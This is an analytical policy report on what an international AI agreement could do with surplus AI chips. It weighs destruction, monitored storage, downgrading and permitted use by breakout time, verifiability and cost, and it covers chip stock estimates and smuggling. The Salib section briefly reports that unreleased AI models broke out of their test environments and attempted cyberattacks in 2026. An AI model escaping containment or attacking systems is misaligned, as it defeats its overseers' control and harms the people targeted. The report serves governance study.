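# Destroying surplus AI chips, storing them under monitoring, or permitting their use

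## AI chips, surplus stocks and the choices for dealing with them

If an international agreement limited artificial intelligence (AI) development, some of the world's AI chips could no longer lawfully be used without restrictions, and the parties would have to decide what to do with them. They could destroy these surplus chips, keep them switched off under inspection, reduce their capabilities, or let them keep running approved work. Governments have made comparable decisions about weapons. The states that banned chemical weapons chose to destroy them, the United States and Russia kept many withdrawn nuclear warheads in reserve, and uranium from dismantled Russian warheads became fuel for American power stations.

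### What AI chips do and how their capacity adds up

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, which engineers first built to draw images and researchers began using for AI around 2010. Here the term covers high-end chips meant for data centres, as it does in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), and excludes the graphics cards in home computers.

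A model consists mainly of its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. Training is the computation that sets or changes those weights. Chips run the model on an example, measure how far its output is from the desired one, adjust the weights to reduce the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answer to a question, without changing its weights. Training a leading model uses thousands of chips at once, linked so closely that they work as one machine, whereas inference consists of many separate jobs that each need far fewer chips. Most AI chips can do both, and an owner can switch them from one to the other by loading different software, so an inspector cannot tell a chip's purpose by looking at it.

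The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, that it uses. As of mid-2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, was the training of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A single H100, a widely used data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, can perform at most 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than longer formats but faster to process. Running continuously at that speed, one H100 would need about 8,000 years to perform as many operations as Grok 4's training used.

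Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calculates a chip's H100-equivalents by dividing the 8-bit operations per second in its specification by the H100's 1,979 trillion. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) rates Amazon's Trainium2 chip at about two thirds of an H100-equivalent. The million or so Trainium2 chips at Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, where the AI company Anthropic trains and runs its models, therefore count as roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents.

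H100-equivalents are a crude measure because they are based on rated speed, and Epoch AI cautions that chips have other strengths and weaknesses. Memory and the links between chips matter a great deal for inference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a task in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Two stocks with the same H100-equivalent total may therefore differ a good deal in how much inference they can do.

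### Why an agreement would limit chips

Sastry and colleagues base their case on the fact that chips are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are information that anyone who has them can copy at almost no cost. They argue that large-scale training is detectable because it takes thousands of chips in a data centre that consumes a great deal of power. The data centre at New Carlisle, for example, is hard to hide because it has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost some $35 billion. Whoever holds a chip can also keep other people from using it, and computing capacity is easy to measure and report.

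The fourth argument is that few firms supply AI chips. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped about 65.5% of the new computing capacity from the five suppliers compared in Voronoi's *Ranked*. Google shipped about a fifth, and AMD, Amazon and China's Huawei shipped far less. Most of these companies design chips but do not manufacture them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. MIRI's *Summary* explains that a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, relies on this bottleneck. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so an agreement could cover most of the stock through five American companies.

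However, nobody has yet counted the chips well. Most suppliers publish no exact sales figures, so You and colleagues infer them from revenue, prices and analysts' reports. For Huawei's output in 2025, the estimates they collected range from 200,000 chips (from the US Commerce Department, which may have counted only chips made entirely within China) to about 800,000 (from the research firm SemiAnalysis). Smuggling adds to the uncertainty, because Epoch AI has to estimate the number of chips smuggled into China largely from indictments and press reports. Inspectors with access to factories and data centres would get more accurate counts, but they would start with declarations that they could check only loosely against public figures.

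Sastry and colleagues also concede that limits on hardware become less effective over time. Better algorithms and faster chips reduce the resources needed for a given result, and some dangerous specialised models need little computing power. A cap set in FLOP or number of chips would become looser each year unless the parties kept lowering it.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No agreement on surplus AI chips is in force, though governments and companies are discussing slowing AI down. Salib (2026) recounts in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slower pace in the autumn of 2026, after unreleased models had broken out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. Salib, writing with Simon Goldstein, argues that China will reject any deal that puts it permanently in second place. By mid-September AI had reached the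 top of the agenda for the next meeting between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Washington's main step since then has been to tighten export controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a new American rule that closes a loophole through which Chinese developers rented American computing power in data centres abroad. The rule was issued days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen. Such controls change who has access to chips but take none out of service, so they create no surplus.

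### How a surplus arises, and how large it could be

Surplus chips are those that a party holds beyond what an agreement lets it use freely. A cap on training can create a surplus by forbidding any run above a set number of FLOP. MIRI's draft sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, one five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. A company could then no longer use a data centre built for training leading models for that purpose. It could use the chips for inference instead, but they would still be surplus, because the other parties would want evidence that the chips were used only for inference. A cap on total computing capacity creates a surplus more directly. It limits each party to a set number of H100-equivalents, and any chips above that number become surplus on the day the cap takes effect.

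The size of the surplus then depends on the size of the stock, which is uncertain by many millions. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* (Liang, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data for July 2026 to put the capacity of just over 60 very large data centres at about 12 million H100-equivalents, roughly 27% of all the AI computing capacity deployed in the world. These figures imply a world stock of about 44 million H100-equivalents, which is probably on the high side because some of the sites are still under construction.

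Adding up sales gives a lower total. *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) puts the stock at 21.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which is compatible with the earlier count of "more than 15 million" in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The five suppliers that Voronoi compares shipped about 4.5 million in the last quarter of 2025. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that new capacity is doubling every nine months, so additions grow by about 26% each quarter. At that pace, the stock would have reached about 34 million in mid-2026 and would stand at about 54 million by the end of the year. A reasonable range for mid-2026 is therefore 34 to 44 million, and the true figure is more likely to be in the lower half.

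With growth this fast, the date of a cap matters nearly as much as its level. If governments had frozen the world stock at its December 2025 size but let production continue, factories would have made some 13 million H100-equivalents of chips in excess of the cap by the following summer.

Most of the stock is in the United States. According to Epoch AI, about 72% of the computing capacity added since 2022 is there and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself. The gap is widening, and in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) puts the American share of new capacity at 78% in the first half of 2026. According to the same article, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but 10% by capacity, because it relies more on slower models. A limit on the number of chips would therefore restrict China more than a limit in H100-equivalents.

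An equal cap for both countries would be the simplest way to address Salib's point about second place, but nearly all of the surplus would be American. Using the lower estimate of the stock, a cap of 3 million H100-equivalents each would leave the United States with a surplus of more than 21 million and China with fewer than half a million. Negotiators could instead ask both sides to give up the same proportion of their chips, which would spread the burden more evenly and preserve the American lead.

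### One chip, four choices

The four choices are easiest to tell apart by following one chip through each. The example here is an H100 in a data centre in Virginia. It is in a server with seven others, is connected to thousands more, and has just become surplus under a new cap.

Destroying a chip means damaging it beyond repair. Technicians pull it from the server, inspectors check its serial number against the owner's declaration, and a shredder breaks it into fragments. The owner can regain the lost capacity only by obtaining another chip.

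Monitored storage means keeping the chip switched off at a declared site where inspectors can confirm that it is still there and unused. The H100 goes into a sealed container in a warehouse, and inspectors return to check the seal. Because the chip still works, the owner's government could break the agreement by having workers open the container, put the chip back in a server and use it to train AI models.

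Engineers can downgrade a chip by altering it or its connections so that it can do less but still works. The H100 stays in Virginia, but it loses the fast links that let it exchange data with chips in other servers. It can still run a modest model, but it cannot usefully take part in a large training run until someone restores the links. How hard that is depends on whether the engineers changed a setting, removed a cable or cut into the chip itself.

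Under permitted use, a chip may run only the kinds of work the agreement allows, and it is monitored for anything else. An H100 stays installed and keeps its connections to other chips and its full speed. It might run a model that answers questions from hospital staff while inspectors, or devices they have installed, look for signs of training. To misuse the chip, the owner needs different software and either a way to evade the monitoring or a willingness to be caught.

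Parties could combine these measures, for example by downgrading a chip and also restricting it to approved work. The measures are still distinct, because downgrading reduces the chip's capabilities, while permitted use restricts what its owner may do with it.

### Three tests and a reference stock

For any of these choices, other parties will first want to know the breakout time, which is how long a violator would need after deciding to break the agreement to gain the forbidden capability, in this case the ability to train models on a large scale. A longer breakout time gives the others more opportunity to notice and respond. Arms control specialists also speak of irreversibility, the degree to which undoing a disarmament step would take time, money and visible effort. Although a shredded chip cannot be reassembled, a state gives up little by destroying its chips if it can buy replacements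 a month later.

The second test is verifiability, meaning how confidently the other parties can establish that the owner is complying and how much access they need to do so. Inspectors need to witness a chip's destruction only once, but they must keep checking a chip in storage or in permitted use for as long as the agreement lasts.

The third, economic loss, covers the value of the hardware given up, the work the chips would have done, and the expense of storing or monitoring them. Reducing this loss tends to shorten breakout time, since chips that can still earn their owner money can usually still be used to train AI models.

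To put numbers on these tests, suppose that one party has a surplus of one million H100-equivalents, installed and working, when an agreement takes effect. This reference stock is between 2 and 3% of the world total in mid-2026. It equals about 1.4 times the capacity of New Carlisle and, scaling from that site's power use, would draw about 1.6 gigawatts. Single sites are approaching that size. By Epoch AI's count, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Broadcom, the American company that supplies Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in a single quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would deliver the reference stock in less than seven weeks. Huawei would need nearly two years at its 2025 rate, which You and colleagues estimate at about 530,000 H100-equivalents a year.

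## How long a return to large-scale training would take

The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* defines breakout time, a term from nuclear arms control, as the time a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. For AI chips, the end point is a trained model that the agreement forbids.

Analysts at Brookings, a research institute in Washington, value the nuclear measure because it lets negotiators compare scenarios numerically, but they object that it leaves out the work of turning uranium into a usable bomb. A training run is likewise only part of building an AI system, since developers run experiments beforehand and do further training and testing afterwards. The estimates below omit those stages, so they are better for comparing the choices than for predicting dates.

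### The steps of a breach

A government that decides to cheat must get working chips, install them with power, cooling and network links, and carry out the training run. If the chips are already running approved work, only the training run takes much time. If they are in storage, workers have to fetch and reinstall them. If the government has destroyed them, it must first make or buy others.

Installation time depends mostly on whether the owner has kept the data centres. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to get delivered hardware earning revenue. By late 2025 it had cut this to "within weeks", according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A finished but empty building takes longer. In its data on construction speeds, Epoch AI allows 150 days from when the roof is completed to when the data centre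 starts operating, for fitting out the interior, installing server racks and connecting the network.

Building a new data centre takes even longer. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far at around four months, and the fastest planned for a site of about a gigawatt at 12 months. Most projects take longer. Large clusters built by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took around 15 months, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, while xAI reached 200 megawatts in six months.

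Sixty days is therefore a reasonable guess for reinstalling stored chips if the halls still have their power and cooling, but it would take far longer if the owner has given up the halls. One site might hold the whole reference stock of one million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expected three American sites (Colossus 2 in Memphis, Meta's Prometheus and OpenAI's Abilene) to reach about that size in the second half of 2026.

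Warning time is the part of the breakout time that remains after the other parties detect the breach. If a violator needs 89 days and inspectors discover the breach on day 30, the others have 59 days of warning. They must also be able to do something useful in that time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower, in which the leader responds to cheating by restarting its own programme. The leader stays ahead only if detecting the breach and restarting together take less time than the follower needs to catch up.

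### The formula and a worked example

A training run is finished when the chips have performed the required number of operations. If N(t) is the number of H100-equivalents operating at time t after the decision, s is the useful speed of each, and C is the size of the run in FLOP, the breakout time T is the solution of

s × ∫₀ᵀ N(t) dt = C.

The integral adds up the number of chips in operation over time, so a thousand chips running for ten days count the same as ten thousand running for one day.

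An illustrative training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would be twice the size of Grok 4's. If each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, the run would take 2.5 × 10¹² chip-seconds, or about 28.9 million chip-days. That speed is about a fifth of the H100's rated maximum for 8-bit numbers. It is lower because chips are idle until data arrives during parts of a training run, and if the developers use 16-bit numbers for accuracy, the rated maximum is only about half as high.

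One million H100-equivalents that are already running would therefore finish in about 29 days. If they were in storage and all came back at once after 60 days of reinstallation, the total would be about 89 days.

If the government has destroyed its stock, the breakout time depends on how fast it gets new chips. Suppose that factories supply 100,000 H100-equivalents a month and that workers install them as they arrive. After m months, the government has 100,000 × m chips, which have run for an average of m/2 months each, for a total of 50,000 × m² chip-months. The training run needs about 951,000 chip-months, so m is about 4.4, and the breakout time is about 133 days.

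Those 133 days are not comparable with the 89 for storage, because a violator with stored chips would also get new chips from the factories. If production continues in every case, a violator would finish in about 28 days with the running chips and about 79 with the stored ones.

| State of the stock at the decision | No new chips | 100,000 new chips a month |
|---|---|---|
| Running | 29 days | 28 days |
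| Stored, 60 days to reinstall | 89 days | 79 days |
| Destroyed | Never | 133 days |

Destroying the chips delays the run by 54 days more than storing them if factories keep making new ones. If production stops and the violator cannot get chips elsewhere, it can never finish the run. Most of the benefit of destroying chips therefore depends on also limiting the production of new ones.

The figure of 133 days assumes that new chips can join a training run already under way, which Epoch AI believes is possible with some engineering effort. If it were not, the violator's fastest option would be to collect chips for about 94 days and then train on them for another 94, 188 days in total. A violator with a stored stock would start on day 60 with nearly 1.2 million chips and finish on day 84. Destroying the stock instead of storing it would then add a more useful but still temporary delay of about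 15 weeks.

### How far the answer depends on the assumptions

The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* explains that estimates of Iran's breakout time varied partly because analysts disagreed about how quickly engineers could reconfigure and install centrifuges. Installation time also affects how soon large-scale AI training could resume. The table below changes one assumption at a time and gives the breakout time in days, with production continuing in every row.

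| Assumption changed | Running | Stored | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 79 | 133 |
| Reinstallation takes 14 days | 28 | 40 | 133 |
| Reinstallation takes 90 days | 28 | 102 | 133 |
| Reinstallation takes 150 days | 28 | 133 | 133 |
| Run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 14 | 67 | 94 |
| Run of 10²⁸ FLOP | 214 | 248 | 420 |
| 44,000 new chips a month | 28 | 84 | 200 |
| 1 million new chips a month | 21 | 42 | 42 |

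If reinstallation takes only two weeks, stored chips can be used almost as soon as running ones. If it takes 150 days, the violator can finish the run on new chips before the stored ones are ready, so storage delays it as long as destruction would. Parties that want storage to be slow to reverse could therefore place restrictions on the buildings as well as the chips, for instance by removing power equipment or storing the chips far from any data centre.

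Destruction causes a longer delay for larger runs, but the delay is always less than the ten months that factories in the example need to remake the stock. The chip supply of a violator that destroyed its chips stays ten months behind that of one that kept them running and received the same deliveries, but the first violator can do some useful training during those months. The extra delay compared with storage is smaller still. After destroying its stock, a violator would need nearly 14 months to complete the run of 10²⁸ FLOP, which is longer than a developer would normally attempt. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer that starts later with better chips and algorithms gets a better result for its money.

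For small runs, by contrast, it would hardly matter what had happened to the old stock, because the limit in MIRI's draft is so low, at 10²⁴ FLOP (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). One million H100-equivalents would exceed it in 42 minutes, and a violator that started with no chips and received 100,000 a month would exceed it in about four days. A run just over the limit would not produce a very capable model by today's standards, though, and the other parties would presumably worry more about the far larger runs that could follow.

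The assumed speed is also open to dispute. Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates that chips achieve half their rated 8-bit speed, which is about two and a half times the speed used here. At that speed, the running stock would finish the illustrative run in about 12 days instead of 29. Reinstallation would still take 60 days, so storage would account for a larger share of the delay.

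### Chip production and the replacement of lost stock

The last two rows of the table correspond roughly to real producers. According to Voronoi, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or just under a million a month, and Huawei shipped 132,000, or 44,000 a month. A violator that could take all of Nvidia's output and install it on arrival would finish the run in about six weeks. Stored chips that took 60 days to reinstall would come back too late to help, so destroying them instead would add no delay. At Huawei's rate, destroying the chips would delay the run by nearly four months more than storing them would.

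The same measure would therefore constrain China much more than the United States, at least for now. Huawei's output depends on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has 73 times as much of it available as Huawei in 2026, and will still have 11 times as much in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

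However, the relevant figure is how many chips a government could still obtain after it broke the agreement and other governments turned against it. For the United States, that could be well below a million a month, because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors in Taiwan and the supply could stop once the breach became known. Huawei's output is smaller, but it comes largely from factories that Beijing controls.

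Chips that customers have bought but not yet installed are another quick source of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that suppliers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were in operation if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. The other four to eight million, several times the reference stock, were in warehouses, on ships or on building sites. An agreement that counted only chips in working data centres would miss them.

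Growth in production also explains how quickly a whole country or the world could replace lost chips. Suppose the world stock is about 54 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and new capacity keeps doubling every nine months. Factories would then add about 14 million in the first quarter of 2027, 18 million in the second and 23 million in the third. At that rate, they would replace half the stock in about five months and 90% in a little over eight.

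A simulation from 2026 supports this for the United States and China separately. It starts from a forecast of the world's computing capacity, each country's share of it, and a model of how computing power drives better algorithms. It then removes part of a country's chips and calculates how much later that country reaches a given level of AI capability. The simulation concerns chips lost to military attack, but its findings on replacement are relevant here. In the simulation, losing 50 to 90% of present chips has very little effect on the date, because each year's new chips outnumber all the earlier ones.

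In the simulation, the longest delay from destroying the leading chip factories was nearly ten times the longest from destroying chips alone. Losing the factories causes less delay as a country's stock of chips grows, because a country that already has most of the chips it needs can do without new ones. Destroying existing chips as well keeps the loss of the factories effective for longer, because the country then has to rely on future production. The longest delays came from also destroying 90% of new capacity every month, but no combination delayed a country by more than about three years if the losses came in the last year before it would have built superhuman AI.

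The simulation assumes a state that is racing to rebuild and will spend whatever it takes to keep to its original schedule. A state that had accepted limits would not be racing until it decided to cheat, and by then it might have let its suppliers and engineers go and dropped its construction plans. But it would have an advantage over a state that had been attacked, because destroying surplus chips under an agreement would leave its data centres standing. The three-year figure is better read as a sign that replacement is hard to prevent than as a forecast of how long it would take under a treaty.

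If the existing stock were destroyed, an agreement would have to keep the violator's supply below about 13,000 H100-equivalents a month for breakout to take more than a year. That is well under a third of what Huawei shipped in late 2025. Breakout time would be inversely proportional to the square root of the production rate, so cutting production from 100,000 chips a month to 10,000 would lengthen it from 133 days to about 420. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* credits the Iran nuclear deal with achieving a breakout time of a year.

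Limits on production would be easier to check than most limits on AI. According to the notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, probably only two or three plants can run the process used to make most AI chips, and two or three companies dominate the production of high-bandwidth memory. The notes propose monitoring both, along with packaging, testing and server assembly. AI chips are also easy to tell from phone processors by their large memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, so factories could keep making other chips.

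The same notes would let chip production continue under monitoring, because new chips have valuable uses, and would ban it only if monitoring it or preventing smuggling proved infeasible. They are stricter about manufacturing equipment than about chips, because a chip typically has a useful life of a few years, whereas a country that built its own factories while in the agreement and then withdrew could make chips for many years.

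Monitoring alone does not lengthen breakout time. If factories run at full speed and deliver chips to inspected sites, a government can still seize those chips. Monitoring would help the other parties detect a seizure sooner. Lower production would leave fewer chips to seize, and if a factory had closed, the violator would also need time to reopen it.

### How better algorithms shorten every figure

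The parties fear a capability, and Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the FLOP needed to reach it by a factor of about three each year, with a plausible range of two to six. At the central estimate, the fixed run size C in the formula becomes C ÷ 3ʸ after y years.

A model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train when the agreement begins would then take about 3.3 × 10²⁶ a year later. With 100,000 new chips a month, the chips left running would finish training it in about nine days instead of 28, and the stored chips in 63 days instead of 79. Breakout time after destruction would fall from 133 days to 77. After two years, new deliveries alone would be enough to finish the training within 44 days, before the stored chips were back in their racks, so destruction would no longer have any advantage over storage.

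These figures assume that algorithms keep improving at the pace of recent years, when researchers had more chips for their experiments every year. Under a cap they would have fewer, and progress might slow. Scher and colleagues would also prohibit some research into better algorithms, using means such as interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations. Ideas are much easier to hide than data centres, so it would be unwise to count on the ban holding completely. Even if the surplus chips were destroyed, better algorithms could still make the chips that remain in lawful use more productive.

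If the stock has been destroyed and algorithms improve threefold in a year, the parties could keep breakout time constant only by cutting chip production to a third of its previous rate. A ceiling of 13,000 chips a month would fall to about 4,400 after one year and under 1,500 after two.

### How much warning remains

If inspectors discover a breach 30 days after the decision, a violator with running chips has already finished in the example where production continues. A violator with stored chips needs another 49 days, and one that destroyed its stock needs another 103. In practice, the detection time would depend on whether the chips had been destroyed, stored or kept in use, because trucks carrying a million chips out of a warehouse are easier to notice than a change of software. Uncounted chips could remove much of the warning time in any of these cases.

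A party can also give up its limits lawfully, under the withdrawal clause. Finke recommends four months' notice, based on the fastest construction time, so that the members could stay ahead of an outsider that had obtained enough chips and was starting to build. Four months is longer than the 79 days for a stored stock but slightly shorter than the 133 days for a destroyed one. Members that had destroyed their surplus would need a somewhat longer notice period, or faster factories, to complete a comparable run in time.

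Warning time can shrink even while everyone complies. In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their computing capacity doubles every six months. Emberson reports a similar doubling time, seven months, for the world as a whole in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. After a year of compliance, the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7. An inspection system that needed ten months to discover cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

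Gan also calculates that the monitoring needed to deter cheating rises in inverse proportion to the shrinking window, so halving the time to respond doubles the required rate of detection. With the payoffs and monitoring costs Gan assumes, neither country would find the agreement worthwhile after about 19 months, or nearly 32 months if monitoring cost half as much. These dates are not predictions, because the payoffs are illustrative and Gan says that no evidence guides some of them. The finding that a shrinking window weakens the agreement is more robust than the dates. In the model, the window shrinks only because computing capacity grows, so if both countries stopped adding chips when the pause began, the follower's catch-up time would not shrink.

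## Destroying surplus chips

In the worked example with continuing production, destroying a million chips delayed a violator 54 days longer than storing them. Advocates of destruction also argue that governments that distrust each other could verify it. A Chinese inspector can watch an American chip go into a shredder, but would find it much harder to tell what a running data centre in Virginia is computing.

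### The argument for destruction

The argument for destroying surplus chips is that nobody can misuse a chip that no longer exists. Supporters can cite *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research organisation Forethought, on the danger of leaving chips intact. Plan A is a proposal to let countries keep accumulating AI chips while an international consortium decides which new algorithms are too dangerous to use. Forethought expects that during the 2030s, more and more companies and countries would have enough chips, and know enough banned techniques, to set off a rapid process of AI improving AI. A single secret project might then reach superintelligence within a week. Destroying chips would remove the hardware from this "dry tinder" but leave the techniques.

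The next premise is that destruction is easier to confirm than proper use. To confirm destruction, an inspector has to identify the chip and watch technicians shred, crush or melt it. Checking proper use means distinguishing permitted from forbidden computation on hardware that can do both.

Destruction still needs rules, because an owner could otherwise write off a thousand chips as scrap and move them to a secret site. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, broken and surplus chips count as working chips until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction. Nobody may destroy chips without oversight or salvage parts from them without permission. Inspectors would also want to test chips before shredding them, because chips wear out and an owner with a quota to fill would hand over the dead ones first.

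Finally, advocates say that destruction needs no lasting inspection. This is true of the destroyed chips, but the parties would still have to watch the remaining chips and the factories that could make replacements. Scher and colleagues note that even a complete ban on making AI chips would require some monitoring to confirm that the factories had closed or were making only other kinds of chips.

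### Greenblatt's proposal for matched cuts

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control, has proposed a simple version in which the United States and China would each destroy a fraction of their chips when AI reached an agreed level of capability. Greenblatt offers this as an answer to the common complaint that nobody could enforce a deal between the two countries to slow AI down. Each government would need a good estimate of the other's stock and a way to watch the destruction, but neither would need to inspect what the other computes.

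Greenblatt concedes that a comprehensive deal would probably be better if the parties carried it out well, because the chips could still be used for safety research or ordinary commercial work. The case for matched cuts is therefore strongest when the parties cannot agree on how to monitor use or lack the time to set up monitoring.

The trigger is the least developed part of the proposal. Scher and colleagues point out that researchers cannot reliably predict when AI systems will acquire dangerous capabilities. If the parties set the trigger at too high a capability level, a dangerous model might already exist when the shredding began, and the surviving chips could run it. The leading country would also reach that level first, and would have to give up chips just when its lead seemed most valuable.

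### What happens when a few chips go uncounted

Inspectors can certify that a million chips are gone without knowing how many are left. One reply to Greenblatt shows how much this matters. Suppose an agreement is meant to destroy 90% of a country's chips, but the other side has failed to count 5% of them. The country keeps the 10% it is allowed and the 5% nobody knows about, so it has 15% of its original stock, half as much again as intended. (If it destroys 90% of only the chips it declares, it keeps 14.5%.)

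The same error matters more as the cut gets deeper:

| Share to be destroyed | Intended remainder | Remainder with 5% hidden | Actual stock relative to intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 1.1 times |
| 90% | 10% | 15% | 1.5 times |
| 99% | 1% | 6% | 6 times |

The same percentage can also represent very different numbers of chips. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If the world had 34 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026 (the lower estimate given earlier) and 72% were in the United States, 5% of the American stock would be about 1.2 million. These chips could complete the illustrative 10²⁷ FLOP training run in about 24 days. The same run would take nearly six months with 5% of the Chinese stock, about 170,000 H100-equivalents.

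Hiding 1.2 million chips while using them would be difficult. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure about sites with 1,000. A government that limited each site to 1,000 would need about 1,200 secret sites. Chips still in their crates draw no power, so inspectors would have to find them through sales records, customs data or informants.

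### How well anyone can count the chips

Greenblatt expects that intelligence agencies could probably estimate the other side's stock to within 5%, partly because nobody is likely to start hiding chips until late, so ordinary business records will exist. Governments could also help by proving to each other how many chips they have. Public estimates are much less accurate. A single mistake in Epoch AI's figures, corrected in April 2026, had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or around 5%. Epoch had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from a residual category.

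China's stock is harder to count. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every known source and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source of computing power | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
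| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

If American negotiators accepted the estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents when the true figure was 4.8 million, China could destroy 90% of the expected stock and still have about 2.3 million, eight times the intended 280,000. This is an extreme case, and declarations and inspections would narrow the range, but the error is far larger than 5%.

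A companion article from ChinaTalk estimates the stock from the work that Chinese companies need chips to do, and also comes to 2.8 million. The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second assumes that only 20% of China's chips are working at any given moment. It divides the country's minimum need, 558,000 H100-equivalents, by that share. If the share were 30%, the total would fall to 1.9 million, and at 10% it would rise to 5.6 million.

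More than a third of the 2.8 million are chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, largely in Southeast Asia. An agreement would have to specify whether these count as Chinese. If they did, a data centre in Malaysia might have to destroy its own equipment to meet China's quota. If they did not, China could destroy chips at home and rent replacements abroad. The American rule of November 2026 against such rentals may have reduced the number rented since ChinaTalk's estimate.

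Estimates of smuggling are the least certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. To estimate the rest, Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling comes to light, and considers anything from 10 to 80% plausible. It checked the result against the number of dealers in China and how much they sell, but that method gives an even wider range.

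In one case in Epoch AI's data, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it inspected the company's sites. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the missing 50,000 reached China. If even the manufacturer cannot account for these chips, a foreign inspector with a list of their serial numbers would not know where to look for them either.

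The estimates also change quickly with the news. ChinaTalk's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents when American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. On 4 December 2026, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026) estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. At New Carlisle's power use per H100-equivalent, that would be a little under a million H100-equivalents, and Nvidia's newer chips would provide more for the same power.

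Nanos and colleagues draw part of their evidence from trade statistics, in which China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records to China. Much of this gap has an innocent explanation, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sent them. The category also includes ordinary servers, but the researchers infer that many of the machines contain AI chips because those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average.

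China would also have doubts about American figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google alone has about 5 million H100-equivalents, mostly in chips of its own design. The confidence interval for those Google-designed chips runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million, a range of 1.4 million, which is half of China's entire estimated stock. The person who raised the 90% example with Greenblatt also thinks that Beijing could reasonably distrust production records created and shared by American manufacturers, and that Washington could distrust Chinese ones. The two governments would probably need access to factory and customs records well before any destruction began, because neither could compile a reliable history of the other's purchases during a crisis.

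### Equal percentages for unequal parties

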